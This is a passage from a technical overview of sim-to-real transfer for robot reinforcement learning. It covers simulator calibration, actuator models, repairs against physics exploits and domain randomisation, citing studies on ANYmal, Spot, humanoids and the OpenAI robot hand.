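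That estimate missed a problem on the cart-pole. The policy had passed because the upper limit was about 55 points, below the threshold of 60, on a scale where a run can earn at most 2,500. Yet every method showed a larger gap between simulation and reality on this machine than on the ball-balancer. Muratore and colleagues suspect that the cart's badly worn plastic drive gear was the cause. If they are right, sampling more of their simulators would not have revealed the problem, because none of them modelled the wear. In a follow-up, *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020), they warn that the bias gets worse when a simulator leaves out physical effects, and they use scores from the real robot to adjust the range of simulators.

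### What makes the overstatement larger

A search that can change the robot's body has more ways to find a simulator's errors. Rosser, Kok and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity*, evolved flapping wings for high lift and low power, then built 13 and measured their lift on a test rig. The four wings with the highest simulated lift, between 12.3 and 13.9 grams, produced only 2.3 to 4.5 grams in reality. The wing that produced the most lift in reality, 10.1 grams, had the lowest simulated lift of the 13, at 2.9 grams.

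The two rankings ran largely in opposite directions. Their Spearman rank correlation, calculated from the published measurements, is about −0.65, on a scale from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones. But complexity alone didn't determine the error. Several wings of middling complexity did better in reality than in simulation, and the large overestimates came mostly from long wings with more parts. The simulator may have modelled long wings less accurately, and selection for lift then favoured them.

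More powerful search methods for the controller don't necessarily help. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* compared several ways of evolving neural networks for swarms of robots. The advanced methods gave no relevant improvement over a simple one, and the few differences that appeared in simulation disappeared on the real robots. The real robots also got stuck against the walls more than the simulated ones, probably because the simulated friction was too low. These results show that a small advantage in simulation may not carry over to real robots. They don't show that stronger search made the policies worse, because the advanced methods hardly scored higher even in simulation.

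Longer training can also fit a policy more closely to one simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. An intermediate amount of extra training on simulated data made simulated scores the most reliable guide to real ones. Too much training fitted the models to peculiarities of the simulator and could make them worse at handling some changes to the task. These models had already trained on other data, so the best amount may be quite different for a policy that learns only in simulation.

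The size of the overstatement also depends on where the policy spends its time. Suppose a simulator is right in 99 situations out of 100 and gives one point too many in the other. A policy that visits them all equally gains an average of 0.01 false points per step, while one that stays in the faulty situation gains one per step. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue on these grounds that average accuracy is the wrong goal for a simulator. They propose judging it by the largest gap, in either direction, between any policy's simulated and real performance. Nobody can check every policy on a real robot, so they approximate this measure using the errors in single steps. In experiments on simple control tasks, their method cut prediction error in the situations that matter most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

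### Policies with similar scores can behave differently on the robot

Late in training, the reward usually levels off and fluctuates within a narrow range, so many policies score about the same. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, tested whether small differences in simulated reward could identify the best of them. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation for up to 20,000 rounds, saved 13 policies from the flat part of the reward curve, and used each one to make the real robot step in place. The ranking by training reward correlated negatively with the real ranking. Rankings from retesting the policies in the MuJoCo simulator were little better, with rank correlations below 0.25.

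Khor and Weng then ranked the policies by a more pessimistic score, an average that gives more weight, up to a set limit, to the moments when a simulated robot did badly. This raised the correlation to as much as 0.55, but that was the best result from several settings of the limit, so it may itself be inflated by selection.

A second test used five policies on an uneven course of foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The simulated and real rankings matched exactly when the reward covered posture, joint movement and stability together. When the reward covered only torso steadiness, the correlation between the rankings was −0.3. Five policies are too few for a firm conclusion, but the contrast shows that a simulator can rank the same policies well on one measure and badly on another.

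An engineer can also compare policies with similar scores by adding random noise to the robot's commands in simulation and checking which policies still succeed. This test exposes behaviour that needs precise timing. It is less likely to expose an exploit like box surfing, which depends on a faulty rule and can still work when the commands are slightly off.

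## Calibrating the simulator and closing known faults

To reduce false high scores, an engineer can start by making the simulator more accurate, especially for the movements the policy will use. The engineer records how the real robot moves and adjusts the simulator until the simulated robot moves the same way. The engineer also blocks known faults before a policy can exploit them. However, a more accurate simulator can be harder to learn in, and a rule that stops an exploit may also stop a useful movement.

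### Sources of error and their symptoms

Aljalbout and colleagues match the common sources of error with the symptoms they produce:

| Source of error | What the simulator usually assumes | Symptom on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Bodies touch at a few points, and friction follows a simple rule | Objects slip, or a grasp becomes unstable |
| Rigid bodies | Nothing bends, and joints have no play | The robot behaves unexpectedly with soft objects |
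| Motors | Full torque arrives at once | Fast movements are late, jerky or unstable |
| Power electronics | Motors obey even the smallest command | Joints jitter or stick near zero speed |
| Battery | Voltage stays constant | Torque falls short when the robot accelerates hard |
| Sensors | Each reading has its own random error | The policy fails when real errors persist or vary with motion |
| Integration | The time step is short enough | Small errors add up over a long task |
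| Wear and heat | The robot never changes | Performance drifts, and new vibrations appear |

Which simulator errors matter most depends on the task. In *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018) tracked a real robot arm with cameras accurate to a millimetre and repeated its movements in several physics engines, mostly at default settings. They concluded that simulators could accurately model an arm's control and geometry, but not its physical interactions with objects.

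For legged robots, the motors are often the main problem. The policy usually picks a target angle for each joint, and a faster controller turns that into a torque:

torque = P × (target angle − actual angle) − D × joint speed

The gains P and D set how hard the joint pulls toward its target and how strongly it resists motion. A simulator that applies the resulting torque instantly leaves out delays, gear friction and motor limits. ANYmal, a four-legged robot, has a delay of about 7.5 milliseconds. One of its joints, moving at top speed, turns almost 4 degrees in that time.

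### System identification

System identification means measuring a real robot in order to set the simulator's parameters. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, describe a procedure that they have used on more than ten robots:

1. Hang the robot in the air so that its legs swing freely. On the ground, unmeasured contact forces would distort the data, and the inertia of the body would mask that of the legs.
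2. Move all the joints at once with a chirp, a back-and-forth motion that gradually speeds up, for 20 to 60 seconds. Record the commands and the joint angles.
3. Send the same commands to 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, each with different parameters. Score each copy by the average squared difference between its joint angles and the real ones.
4. Use an evolutionary search to generate new parameters from the best copies, and repeat until the error stops falling.
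5. Test the fitted simulator on motion that played no part in the fit.

The chirp works because different forces dominate at different speeds. For a swing of a given width, the torque needed to overcome inertia grows with the square of the frequency, so it is 10,000 times larger at ten swings a second than at one every ten seconds. The torque needed to overcome damping grows only in proportion to the frequency, and dry friction hardly changes. The chirp should also cover the movements that the policy will make. Bjelonic and colleagues recommend that it reach at least twice the highest frequency expected in the robot's gait.

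For a robot with 12 motors, the search sets 49 numbers: the inertia, damping, friction and angle offset of each joint, and one delay for the whole robot. The search took 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

A simulator can closely match a robot's motion even when some of its fitted parameters are wrong. Leaving friction aside, doubling a joint's inertia, its damping and both of its gains produces the same motion, so joint angles alone aren't enough to detect the mistake. Bjelonic and colleagues therefore take the gains as known and fit only the other parameters. On one of their robots, Tytan, the fitted inertia of a hip joint was still about four times the value expected from the motor. They attribute part of the excess to design files that underestimated the leg's inertia, which the fitted joint inertia then compensated for.

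Testing on new motion guards against a fit that works for only one recording. Bjelonic and colleagues fitted Tytan's parameters at one pair of gains and tested them at gains more than twice as high. On a smaller robot, they tested with joints that jumped to random angles every half second. In both tests, the simulated joints stayed close to the real ones.

They then trained three walking policies for ANYmal. The one trained without a motor model failed within about three seconds, and a crane had to catch the robot. The policy trained in the fitted simulator walked at about 0.85 metres per second when commanded to walk at 1. The calibration used only about 20 seconds of recorded motion. But the fitted simulator did not model the battery. In a later running test, the simulated ANYmal reached about 4 metres per second, while the real one peaked near 3 because its battery hit a current limit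 of 32 amperes.

### What calibration changed on Spot and Saturn Lite

Calibration can also raise a robot's top speed. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, fitted eight parameters for Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Two described friction in the joints, and six described how much torque the knees could deliver at each speed. They recorded a first policy on the real robot, then used an evolutionary search to find parameters that made the distribution of simulated joint angles, joint speeds and commands match the real one. A step-by-step comparison would have been less useful, because a small early difference grows until the two runs no longer match. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) also compares distributions and uses the same kind of search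 to fit joint friction and inertia.

Miller and colleagues estimated the friction in Spot's knees at 0.18 newton-metres, more than 20 times the value for its hips. A policy retrained with the fitted parameters sustained 5.2 metres per second, up from 3.7. They also made small changes to the reward before retraining, so calibration may not explain the whole gain. Their simulator still left out limits on how the robot distributes power, and the real legs swung forward more slowly than the simulated ones.

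In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32 kg six-legged robot called Saturn Lite. Their first policies could walk backward but fell when walking forward, because the simulator omitted static friction, the resistance a joint must overcome before it starts to turn. They measured 0.442 newton-metres of static friction in a lower-leg motor, against 0.048 in the same joint of the Unitree Go1, a common research robot. Removing the rubber seals that keep water out of the motor cut the friction by 70%.

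With the measured friction entered in the simulator, the simulated robot stood still throughout training, probably because the friction absorbed the small random movements from which it would have learned to walk. Adding the friction in stages let it learn, but the real robot then shook so badly that it could hardly stand. Varying the friction during training from zero to 1.2 times the measured value enabled the real robot to walk steadily and climb stairs.

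### Learned models of the motors

Some motors are too complicated to model with a short list of parameters. Each joint of the legged robot ANYmal has a spring between the motor and the leg, and several layers of software that add delays. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator's actuator model with a neural network, which they called an actuator net. They recorded commands and torques on the real robot and trained the network to predict the torque each command would produce. During policy training, the network supplied the torques, and an ordinary physics engine computed how the body moved.

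This division let the simulator run at nearly 500,000 steps per second on a personal computer. The resulting policy broke ANYmal's speed record by 25%, and in a test at four commanded speeds, the real robot's average speed was within 2.2% of the command. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) simplified the design with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of past readings and so needs only the current ones as input.

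An actuator net is reliable only for the kinds of motion in its training data. Hu and colleagues trained one for Saturn Lite on recordings of the robot walking backward on flat ground, the only direction it could walk without falling. With that network in the simulator, they trained a policy that could walk forward on flat ground but couldn't climb stairs. Actuator nets of this kind also need torque measurements, and many robots have no torque sensors.

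Actuator nets are still in use, including a current version from ANYmal's manufacturer, but several recent projects instead fit a few physical parameters from joint angles. Bjelonic and colleagues compared the two approaches on ANYmal with its legs in the air. Their fitted simulator followed the real joints more closely than the manufacturer's network, which was off by about 5 degrees in one joint. But policies trained with either model walked about equally well.

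In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) compared several models of a single motor on recordings held back from training. A network trained on data from a separate test stand, mostly at steady speeds, had an average error of 0.81 degrees. A network fitted to the motor's ordinary movements had an error of 0.43 degrees, and a model with three physical parameters had an error of 0.50 degrees. The second network used about 1,200 weights to get an error 0.07 degrees lower than the three-parameter model's, and the more flexible models were also more likely to fit noise in the measurements.

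On a small walking robot, Kovalev and colleagues then compared a policy trained with the simulator's default motor settings with one trained with fitted settings. In seven-second runs, the default policy covered 1.12 metres and veered 109 degrees off course on average, while the fitted policy covered 1.64 metres and veered 27 degrees. Default settings are a weak standard of comparison, but many teams start with them when a manufacturer publishes no motor data.

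### Repairs aimed at exploits

Calibration sets parameters within the simulator's existing rules. It doesn't prevent a body from gaining energy in a badly computed collision, so engineers also add fixes for particular exploits.

A shorter time step is the least restrictive fix because it forbids nothing that a real robot could do, but it can require much more computation. Collins and colleagues ran MuJoCo with a step of 0.1 milliseconds to keep their simulated arm stable, which means 10,000 steps for each second of motion. A shorter step also can't fix every model. In ODE, another engine they used, the simulation was unstable, apparently because parts of the arm kept colliding with each other, and no parameter setting fixed it.

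Contact damping, one of the repairs to Cheney's soft robots, removes real bounce if it is set too high, and a robot could never learn to dribble a ball that doesn't bounce. Engineers can also make the engine separate overlapping bodies gradually. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes policies that put an object in the right place before the simulator threw it out again. In one case, a can shot away within a single physics step, too quickly for the video to show the cause. When the same recorded actions ran again with the overlap removed over several steps, the can stayed put and the attempt counted as a success. But gradual separation lets hard objects overlap for longer, as if they were slightly soft, which may spoil tasks that depend on a tight fit.

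Torque limits stop a policy from using torque that the real motors can't produce. Limits that match the motors exclude nothing the real robot can do, but a cautious guess can exclude a lot. The search for Spot's parameters started with a knee limit of 70 newton-metres and ended at 97, so a simulator that kept the first value would have ruled out more than a quarter of the available torque.

Penalties on torque or energy discourage violent movements without forbidding them. Bjelonic and colleagues use an energy penalty mainly to save battery power. Part of it represents heat lost in the motor, which grows with the square of the torque, so doubling the torque for half as long wastes twice as much heat. This heavily penalizes the sudden bursts that some exploits rely on, but it also penalizes legitimate jumps and quick steps to recover from a push. Large penalties early in training can prevent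 a robot from learning to walk, so Bjelonic and colleagues phase theirs in, typically reaching half strength after 500 rounds of training. Because a penalty doesn't correct the simulator's physics, a policy will still use an exploit if it gains more reward than the penalty takes away.

Another repair is to end a run when the robot reaches a state it should never be in, such as when two bodies overlap too deeply or energy appears from nowhere. In practice, the rule often covers falls too. Seo and colleagues, working with humanoids, and Miller and colleagues, working with Spot, both ended a run when anything but the feet touched the ground. A robot trained under this rule can't learn to get up. Hwangbo and colleagues taught ANYmal to get up, which required many contacts between its body, its legs and the ground.

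If most steps bring penalties, ending runs early can let a policy score better by falling over at once. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025), which trains humanoids to copy human movement, counters this with a reward of 300 for every step that the robot stays up and a penalty of 500 for failing.

Training a robot to copy recorded movement helps guard against exploits. If the reward depends on how closely the robot follows a person's walk, vibrating across the floor earns very little. The same reward would discourage legitimate but unusual solutions, such as the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows. Imitation also doesn't prevent every exploit, since *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* still includes two penalties meant to discourage policies from exploiting the simulator's physics.

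The reference movement can also be wrong. Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation*, generate their references with a neural network, which sometimes produces movements where the feet slide or sink into the floor. They generate several versions of each movement, check them for these faults and keep the best. They also found that a robot could copy the posture of someone pushing a box without moving the box. To prevent this, they added rewards for bringing the hands close to the object and for moving it correctly.

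### When accuracy gets in the way of learning

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, argue that the pursuit of accuracy can go too far. Their first objection, a practical one, is that engines compute contact differently, so parameters fitted for one may be wrong in another. This can lead to what they call "simulator lock-in", where a team that has spent months validating one simulator finds it impractical to switch, even when another has better training tools.

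Their second objection is that it can be hard for a policy to learn in an accurate model of a large robot. Early in training, the policy explores by sending random target angles to the joints. A heavy robot needs a high gain P to hold itself up, so even a small random change in the target requires a large torque. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its weight grows eightfold and its limbs become twice as long, so the required gain grows 16-fold. Motors scaled up the same way deliver only about eight times the torque.

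For example, suppose a small robot has a gain of 50 newton-metres per radian and a maximum torque of 25 newton-metres. A stationary joint reaches that maximum when its target is half a radian away, or about 29 degrees. For a robot twice its size, the gain is 800 and the maximum torque is 200, so the joint reaches its maximum at about 14 degrees. Beyond that angle, every command produces the same torque, so the policy learns little from trying different ones. Lower gains would make exploration easier, but Morgenstein and colleagues argue that the policy would then transfer poorly to the real robot.

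Saturn Lite stood still when its simulator included the measured friction, which supports the general point that realism can hinder learning. The argument about gains seems to apply less to four-legged robots. On ANYmal, Bjelonic and colleagues used a gain of 85 newton-metres per radian with a maximum torque of 89 newton-metres, so the target joint angle can be about 60 degrees from the current one before the motor reaches its limit. They used the same low gains in simulation and on the robot, and their policy still transferred.

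Morgenstein and colleagues propose splitting the work between two simulators, and they tried this on Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik:

1. They trained a first policy in IsaacLab, a training program with good learning tools, using a deliberately simple model of Apollo. It had low gains, no joint friction, no delays and no limits on torque or speed.
2. Alongside the policy, they trained a second network to predict the robot's next pose and which feet would be touching the ground.
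3. They then trained a new policy in MuJoCo, using a detailed model of Apollo that they had checked against the hardware. This policy earned reward for following the poses that the second network predicted.
4. They ran the new policy on the real robot with no further training.

The second policy copies only the first policy's movements. The first policy's motor commands would be useless in MuJoCo, where the gains are higher and the motors have limits, so the second policy has to learn its own commands for the same poses. This should also filter out some exploits, such as a leap that needs impossible torque, because the second policy could not reproduce them in the more accurate model. It would not catch an error that both simulators share.

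The evidence for the method is thin. *Too Much of a Good Thing* is a position paper with one case study. It plots the second network's predictions against the simulated robot's actual joint angles, but it reports no success rate or walking speed for the real Apollo. It also doesn't compare the result with a policy trained in the detailed MuJoCo model from the start, so it is unclear how much the extra simulator helped.

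## Training across varied simulators: domain randomisation

Calibration narrows the range of possible values for a friction coefficient or delay, but it never gives the exact value, which drifts as the robot heats up and wears. Engineers therefore often train one policy across many simulators with slightly different physics, so that the policy can't depend on one set of values. This method, called domain randomisation, works well against errors in a simulator's parameters, but it doesn't remove an exploit that increases the reward in every version of the simulator.

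### The method

Domain randomisation changes the ordinary training loop only slightly:

1. List the parameters whose true values are uncertain, such as masses, friction and delays, and choose a range for each.
2. At the start of each run, draw a value for every parameter at random and set the simulator to those values.
3. Let the policy act until the run ends, without access to the values.
4. After a batch of runs, adjust the policy to raise its average return across all the simulators in the batch, then go back to step 2.

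*Physical AI* (2026), an overview of machine learning for robots, writes the goal as a formula. In the notation used earlier for simulation optimisation bias, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ J(π, ξ) ]

across all the parameter sets ξ that the engineer's ranges allow.

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a robot hand in simulation, multiplying masses by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, friction coefficients by 0.7 to 1.3, and joint damping by 0.3 to 3. They centred many of these ranges on calibrated values and kept each draw fixed for a whole run. They also added noise to the sensor readings and imitated several faults of the real hand that the physics engine left out. For example, half of the motors on average responded about 80 milliseconds late, and the simulated tracking system sometimes lost track of a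 fingertip for a second.

### Which exploits it removes

Suppose a walking robot might face any of five friction values, all equally likely. Gait A works well at the first value but fails at the others, while gait B is adequate at all five. In a third behaviour, the robot lets its feet sink into the ground so that the physics engine throws it forward, as in the landing example.

| | Friction 1 | Friction 2 | Friction 3 | Friction 4 | Friction 5 | Average |
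|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait A | 10 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −2 |
| Gait B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sinking | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

An engineer who trains only at the first friction value gets gait A, while one who trains at all five gets gait B. Training at all five would favour gait A over gait B only if the first value came up in more than 73% of the runs.

Randomising friction does not prevent the sinking exploit, which remains the best strategy at every friction value. The exploit comes from a structural error in how the engine computes contact. All five simulators share this error, so randomising over a wider range of values would not fix it.

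To remove the sinking, the engineer has to include simulators in which it fails. Suppose the exploit earns nothing in simulators with a short time step and still earns 12 in those with a long one. Its average then exceeds gait B's 6 whenever more than half of the simulators have the long step. Adding a few accurate simulators is therefore not enough. The exploit has to fail often enough, or badly enough, to bring its average below gait B's.

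### From noisy sensors to a Rubik's cube

Roboticists were adding random variation to simulators in the 1990s. In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested the idea on the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors. They built a simulator from measurements of the robot, evolved controllers in it at different noise levels, and loaded them onto the real robot. Its behaviour matched the simulation best when the simulated noise was about as large as the real noise.

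Jakobi later turned this into a general rule, known as the envelope of noise. Some features of a simulator model something real, and others are artefacts of its code. Jakobi proposed varying the artefacts at random from trial to trial, so that no controller that depended on them could perform reliably well. This is close to a general method for preventing physics exploits, but the engineer has to know which features are artefacts.

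In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network only on randomised simulated images to locate real objects. Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine flew a real drone with a policy trained only on rendered scenes. By 2018, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues had extended the method from the appearance of scenes to their physics, as had Jie Tan and colleagues, who used it on four-legged robots.

Domain randomisation can greatly improve how well vision networks transfer from simulated to real images. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained networks to estimate a cube's orientation from three camera images. Without randomisation, the error was about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomisation, it was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 in reality, so choosing the network with the lower simulated error would have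 meant choosing the one that failed on real images.

Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI ran one of the clearest tests of domain randomisation for control, using a robot hand. The policy had to turn a block in the palm to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or completed 50 rotations. The researchers trained five policies with different parts of the randomisation removed, and gave each one ten trials on the real hand.

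| Training | Median rotations | Mean rotations |
|---|---|---|
| All randomisation | 13 | 18.8 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| No variation in physical parameters | 2 | 3.5 |
| None of the added hardware faults | 2 | 3.5 |
| No randomisation | 0 | 1.1 |

The researchers alternated between the policies during testing so that wear on the hand would not favour one of them. Ten trials give only a rough median, because the best policy's results ranged from 1 rotation to 50, but the contrast with no randomisation is too large to be luck. Leaving sensor noise out of training made little clear difference here because an accurate motion-capture system tracked the block. When cameras tracked it instead, leaving out the noise cut the median from 11.5 rotations to 3.5.

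Randomisation made training much slower. Learning to rotate the block took about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of real time) without randomisation and about 100 years (50 hours of real time) with it.

It also left a large performance gap. The best policy had a median of 50 rotations in simulation and 13 in reality. Some of the simulator's remaining errors were structural. The real hand pulls its joints with tendons and has soft contact surfaces, but the simulator applied torque directly to the joints and treated every surface as rigid. The real block also sometimes caught on a screw hole that the simulated hand didn't have.

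For the Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues stopped choosing the ranges by hand. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, widens each range as the policy improves:

1. Start with a single simulator, calibrated to the real hand.
2. Pick one parameter, set it to the edge of its current range, draw the others as usual, and record how well the policy does.
3. After enough of these tests, move that edge outward if the average result is above an upper threshold, and inward if it is below a lower one.
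4. Meanwhile, keep training the policy on simulators drawn from the current ranges.

They first tried automatic ranges on the block task. The 2018 policy, which had originally achieved a median of 13 rotations, now achieved 2, presumably because both the hand and the simulator had changed. A new policy trained with the hand-picked 2018 ranges achieved 1, while one trained for the same time with automatic ranges achieved 11.5. The policy with the widest ranges reached 42, but it had also trained for much longer and on more computers, so the comparison between 1 and 11.5 is better evidence for the effect of the ranges.

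An ordinary program worked out the moves to solve the Rubik's cube, and the policy only had to carry them out. Solving a full scramble took 43 steps, made up of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best policy completed it in 2 of 10 trials and got at least halfway in 6. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face. With cameras alone, the policy never finished and got halfway twice. Training used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, and by the end simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

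### Policies that work out which simulator they are in

A policy that reacts only to its current sensor readings often has to compromise between simulators. A policy with memory can also infer the physics from what just happened, such as how far a foot slipped. In the example with two gaits, a policy that quickly recognised the friction could use gait A at the first value and gait B at the others, averaging 6.8 instead of the 6 that gait B earns alone.

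The same ability can bring back an exploit that works in only some simulators. A policy with memory can try the exploit, continue if it works and switch to an ordinary gait if it doesn't. This may do no harm on a real robot if one failed attempt has minor consequences, but randomisation doesn't necessarily remove the exploit from the policy.

Memory helped the robot hand. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that policies without it managed a median of 3 or 3.5 rotations, compared with 13 for the policy with memory, although they ran these tests at different times. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, they could predict from its memory, with 80% accuracy, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials with the cube and found that the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about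 4 seconds. When they erased the memory partway through a trial, the next flip also took longer.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, separated the walking from the inference. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, trains two networks for a 12 kg four-legged robot called the A1:

1. Train a walking policy with access to 17 facts about the simulated world, including the load, the friction, the strength of each motor and the height of the ground. A small network compresses these facts into 8 numbers before the policy sees them.
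2. Train a second network, the adaptation module, to estimate those 8 numbers from the last half second of joint movements and commands. A joint that moves less than commanded, for instance, may indicate a heavy load.
3. On the robot, where nobody can supply the 17 facts, feed the policy the module's estimates. The policy chooses an action 100 times a second, and the module updates its estimate 10 times a second.

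In step 2, the simulated robot walks using the module's estimates, including the bad early ones. If it walked with perfect information, the module would train only on smooth walking, with no examples of recovering from a stumble.

Estimating 8 numbers is easier than estimating the physical facts, because different facts can have the same effect on the robot's movement. The module doesn't need to tell them apart if they call for the same response. Kumar and colleagues compared several policies in simulation, in conditions slightly more varied than those in training:

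| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Uses the true facts | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| Ordinary domain randomisation | 62.4% |
| Estimates the physical facts themselves | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation with the module switched off | 52.1% |

On the real A1, the method often succeeded with a 12 kg load, twice the largest load in training. The robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs and walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70%, although its training had included no stairs. To avoid damaging the robot, Kumar and colleagues limited the hardware comparisons to the manufacturer's controller and their own policy without the module. The evidence that the method outperforms ordinary domain randomisation therefore comes only from simulation.

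### Varying the structure of the simulator

Engineers can randomise some of a simulator's structural faults, such as its fixed time step. For the robot hand, Andrychowicz and colleagues lengthened each 8-millisecond physics step by a random amount, which averaged between 0.1 and 0.8 milliseconds depending on the run. The policy then can't time a movement to coincide with the engine's checks for contact.

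Random timing weakens a collision exploit but may not remove it. In the earlier landing example with the 10-millisecond step, a foot that lands at a random moment between checks still leaves at about 4.5 metres per second on average, which is half the speed of the best-timed landing but far above the correct speed. To make the exploit not worth using, the engineer would also need many simulators with much shorter steps, which take longer to run.

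Another approach is to add disturbances that represent effects the simulator leaves out. Andrychowicz and colleagues occasionally pushed the block with small random forces, and Akkaya and colleagues generated disturbances with random neural networks. Such disturbances make a policy less dependent on exact physics. But a policy can still exploit a simulator flaw that gives a large, dependable advantage, such as the one that let players surf on boxes in hide-and-seek.

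A more thorough approach is to train in several physics engines at once. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *PolySim* that changing an engine's parameters leaves its contact solver and integration method unchanged. They trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to copy 14 recorded human motions in three simulators, IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis, then tested it in MuJoCo. An attempt counted as a failure if the body's average position error ever exceeded half a metre.

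Policies trained in one simulator often failed in another. A policy trained in IsaacGym succeeded every time there, but only 32% of the time in IsaacSim and 23% in Genesis. In MuJoCo, which was not used for training, the success rates were about 4% after training in IsaacSim, 12% after Genesis and 50% after IsaacGym. Training in all three raised the rate to about 56%. Lei and colleagues emphasise the gain of 52.8 percentage points over IsaacSim, but the gain over IsaacGym, the best single simulator, was only 6.4 points.

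Adding a second simulator didn't always help. A policy trained in both IsaacSim and Genesis succeeded in 10% of MuJoCo tests, slightly less than one trained in Genesis alone. In a separate test on one motion, policies trained in a single simulator with randomised parameters succeeded 10% of the time in MuJoCo, and so did a policy trained in two simulators without randomised parameters. The policy trained in three simulators succeeded every time.

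Training in all three simulators in parallel took 5.0 seconds per round, compared with 4.7 for the slowest one alone. This also worked better than using them one after another, which made policies lose some of what they had learned earlier. Lei and colleagues report that their policies worked on a real G1 in every case, but give no error figures. These policies also trained with randomised parameters, so the hardware test doesn't show how much using several simulators helped.

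The mathematical argument for mixing simulators is also limited. It assumes that some weighted mixture is closer to reality than any single simulator, and that the mixture uses the best weights. Nobody can find those weights without already knowing how the real world behaves.

A second physics engine is a useful defence because it can expose faults that nobody has noticed. An engineer can vary a time step only after realising that it matters, but two engines may simulate a collision differently even if nobody suspected a problem there. This defence fails when both engines make the same error, such as treating a robot's rubber feet as rigid.

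### When randomised training is close to optimal

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, ask how much a randomised policy loses compared with the best possible policy for the real robot:

loss(π) = J(best policy for reality, reality) − J(π, reality)

This differs from the performance gap, which compares one policy's scores in two environments. Chen and colleagues study an idealised case with M equally likely simulators, one of which matches reality exactly. They assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return across the simulators, and that this policy has memory.

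The central step of their proof is short:

1. Suppose that some policy loses at most C in every simulator. It might spend a little time testing its surroundings and then act in the best way for them. Its losses across all M simulators add up to at most M × C.
2. The randomised policy has the highest average return, so its losses can't add up to more than that.
3. No loss can be negative. The randomised policy's loss in any one simulator, including the one that matches reality, is therefore at most M × C.

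Most of the remaining work is to construct a policy with a small C. For a run of H steps, Chen and colleagues prove that the randomised policy's loss is at most a constant times

D × √( M³ × H × log(MH) )

Here D is an upper limit on the average number of steps the robot needs to get from any state to any other by the quickest route. Ignoring the logarithm, making the run four times as long doubles the limit on total loss, so the limit on loss per step halves. This is because a policy with memory loses most at the start, while it is still identifying which simulator it is in. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, the policy can identify the right one sooner, and the limit on total loss grows even more slowly with the length of the run.

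Real parameters such as friction vary continuously, so no draw matches reality exactly. Chen and colleagues then replace M with one divided by the share of draws that land close to reality, and add a small term for the remaining difference. If one draw in 100 lands close enough, the first part of the limit is 100 × C. The share can shrink quickly when many parameters vary. If each of ten parameters must fall in the correct half of its range, only about one draw in 1,000 qualifies. *Physical AI* likewise notes that a range that includes the true value is of little use if hardly any draws fall near it.

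The theory requires reality to be among the simulators, or close to one of them, which rules out a large structural fault that they all share. The robot must also be able to get from any state to any other, and a hand that drops its block on the floor can't pick it up again. Without this condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the run. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) adds that all the limits on this loss known to its authors require at least a finite number of possible actions, while most robots choose from a continuous range. The theory explains why memory and well-placed ranges help, but it doesn't guarantee success for any particular robot.

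### How wide the ranges should be

Wide ranges can make a policy too cautious. Suppose a gait earns 9 at each of the three middle friction values in the earlier example and loses 5 at each of the two extremes. Its average is 3.4, so training across all five values still produces gait B, which earns 6. If the real floor always has one of the middle values, the robot earns 3 points less than it would have if training had left out the extremes.

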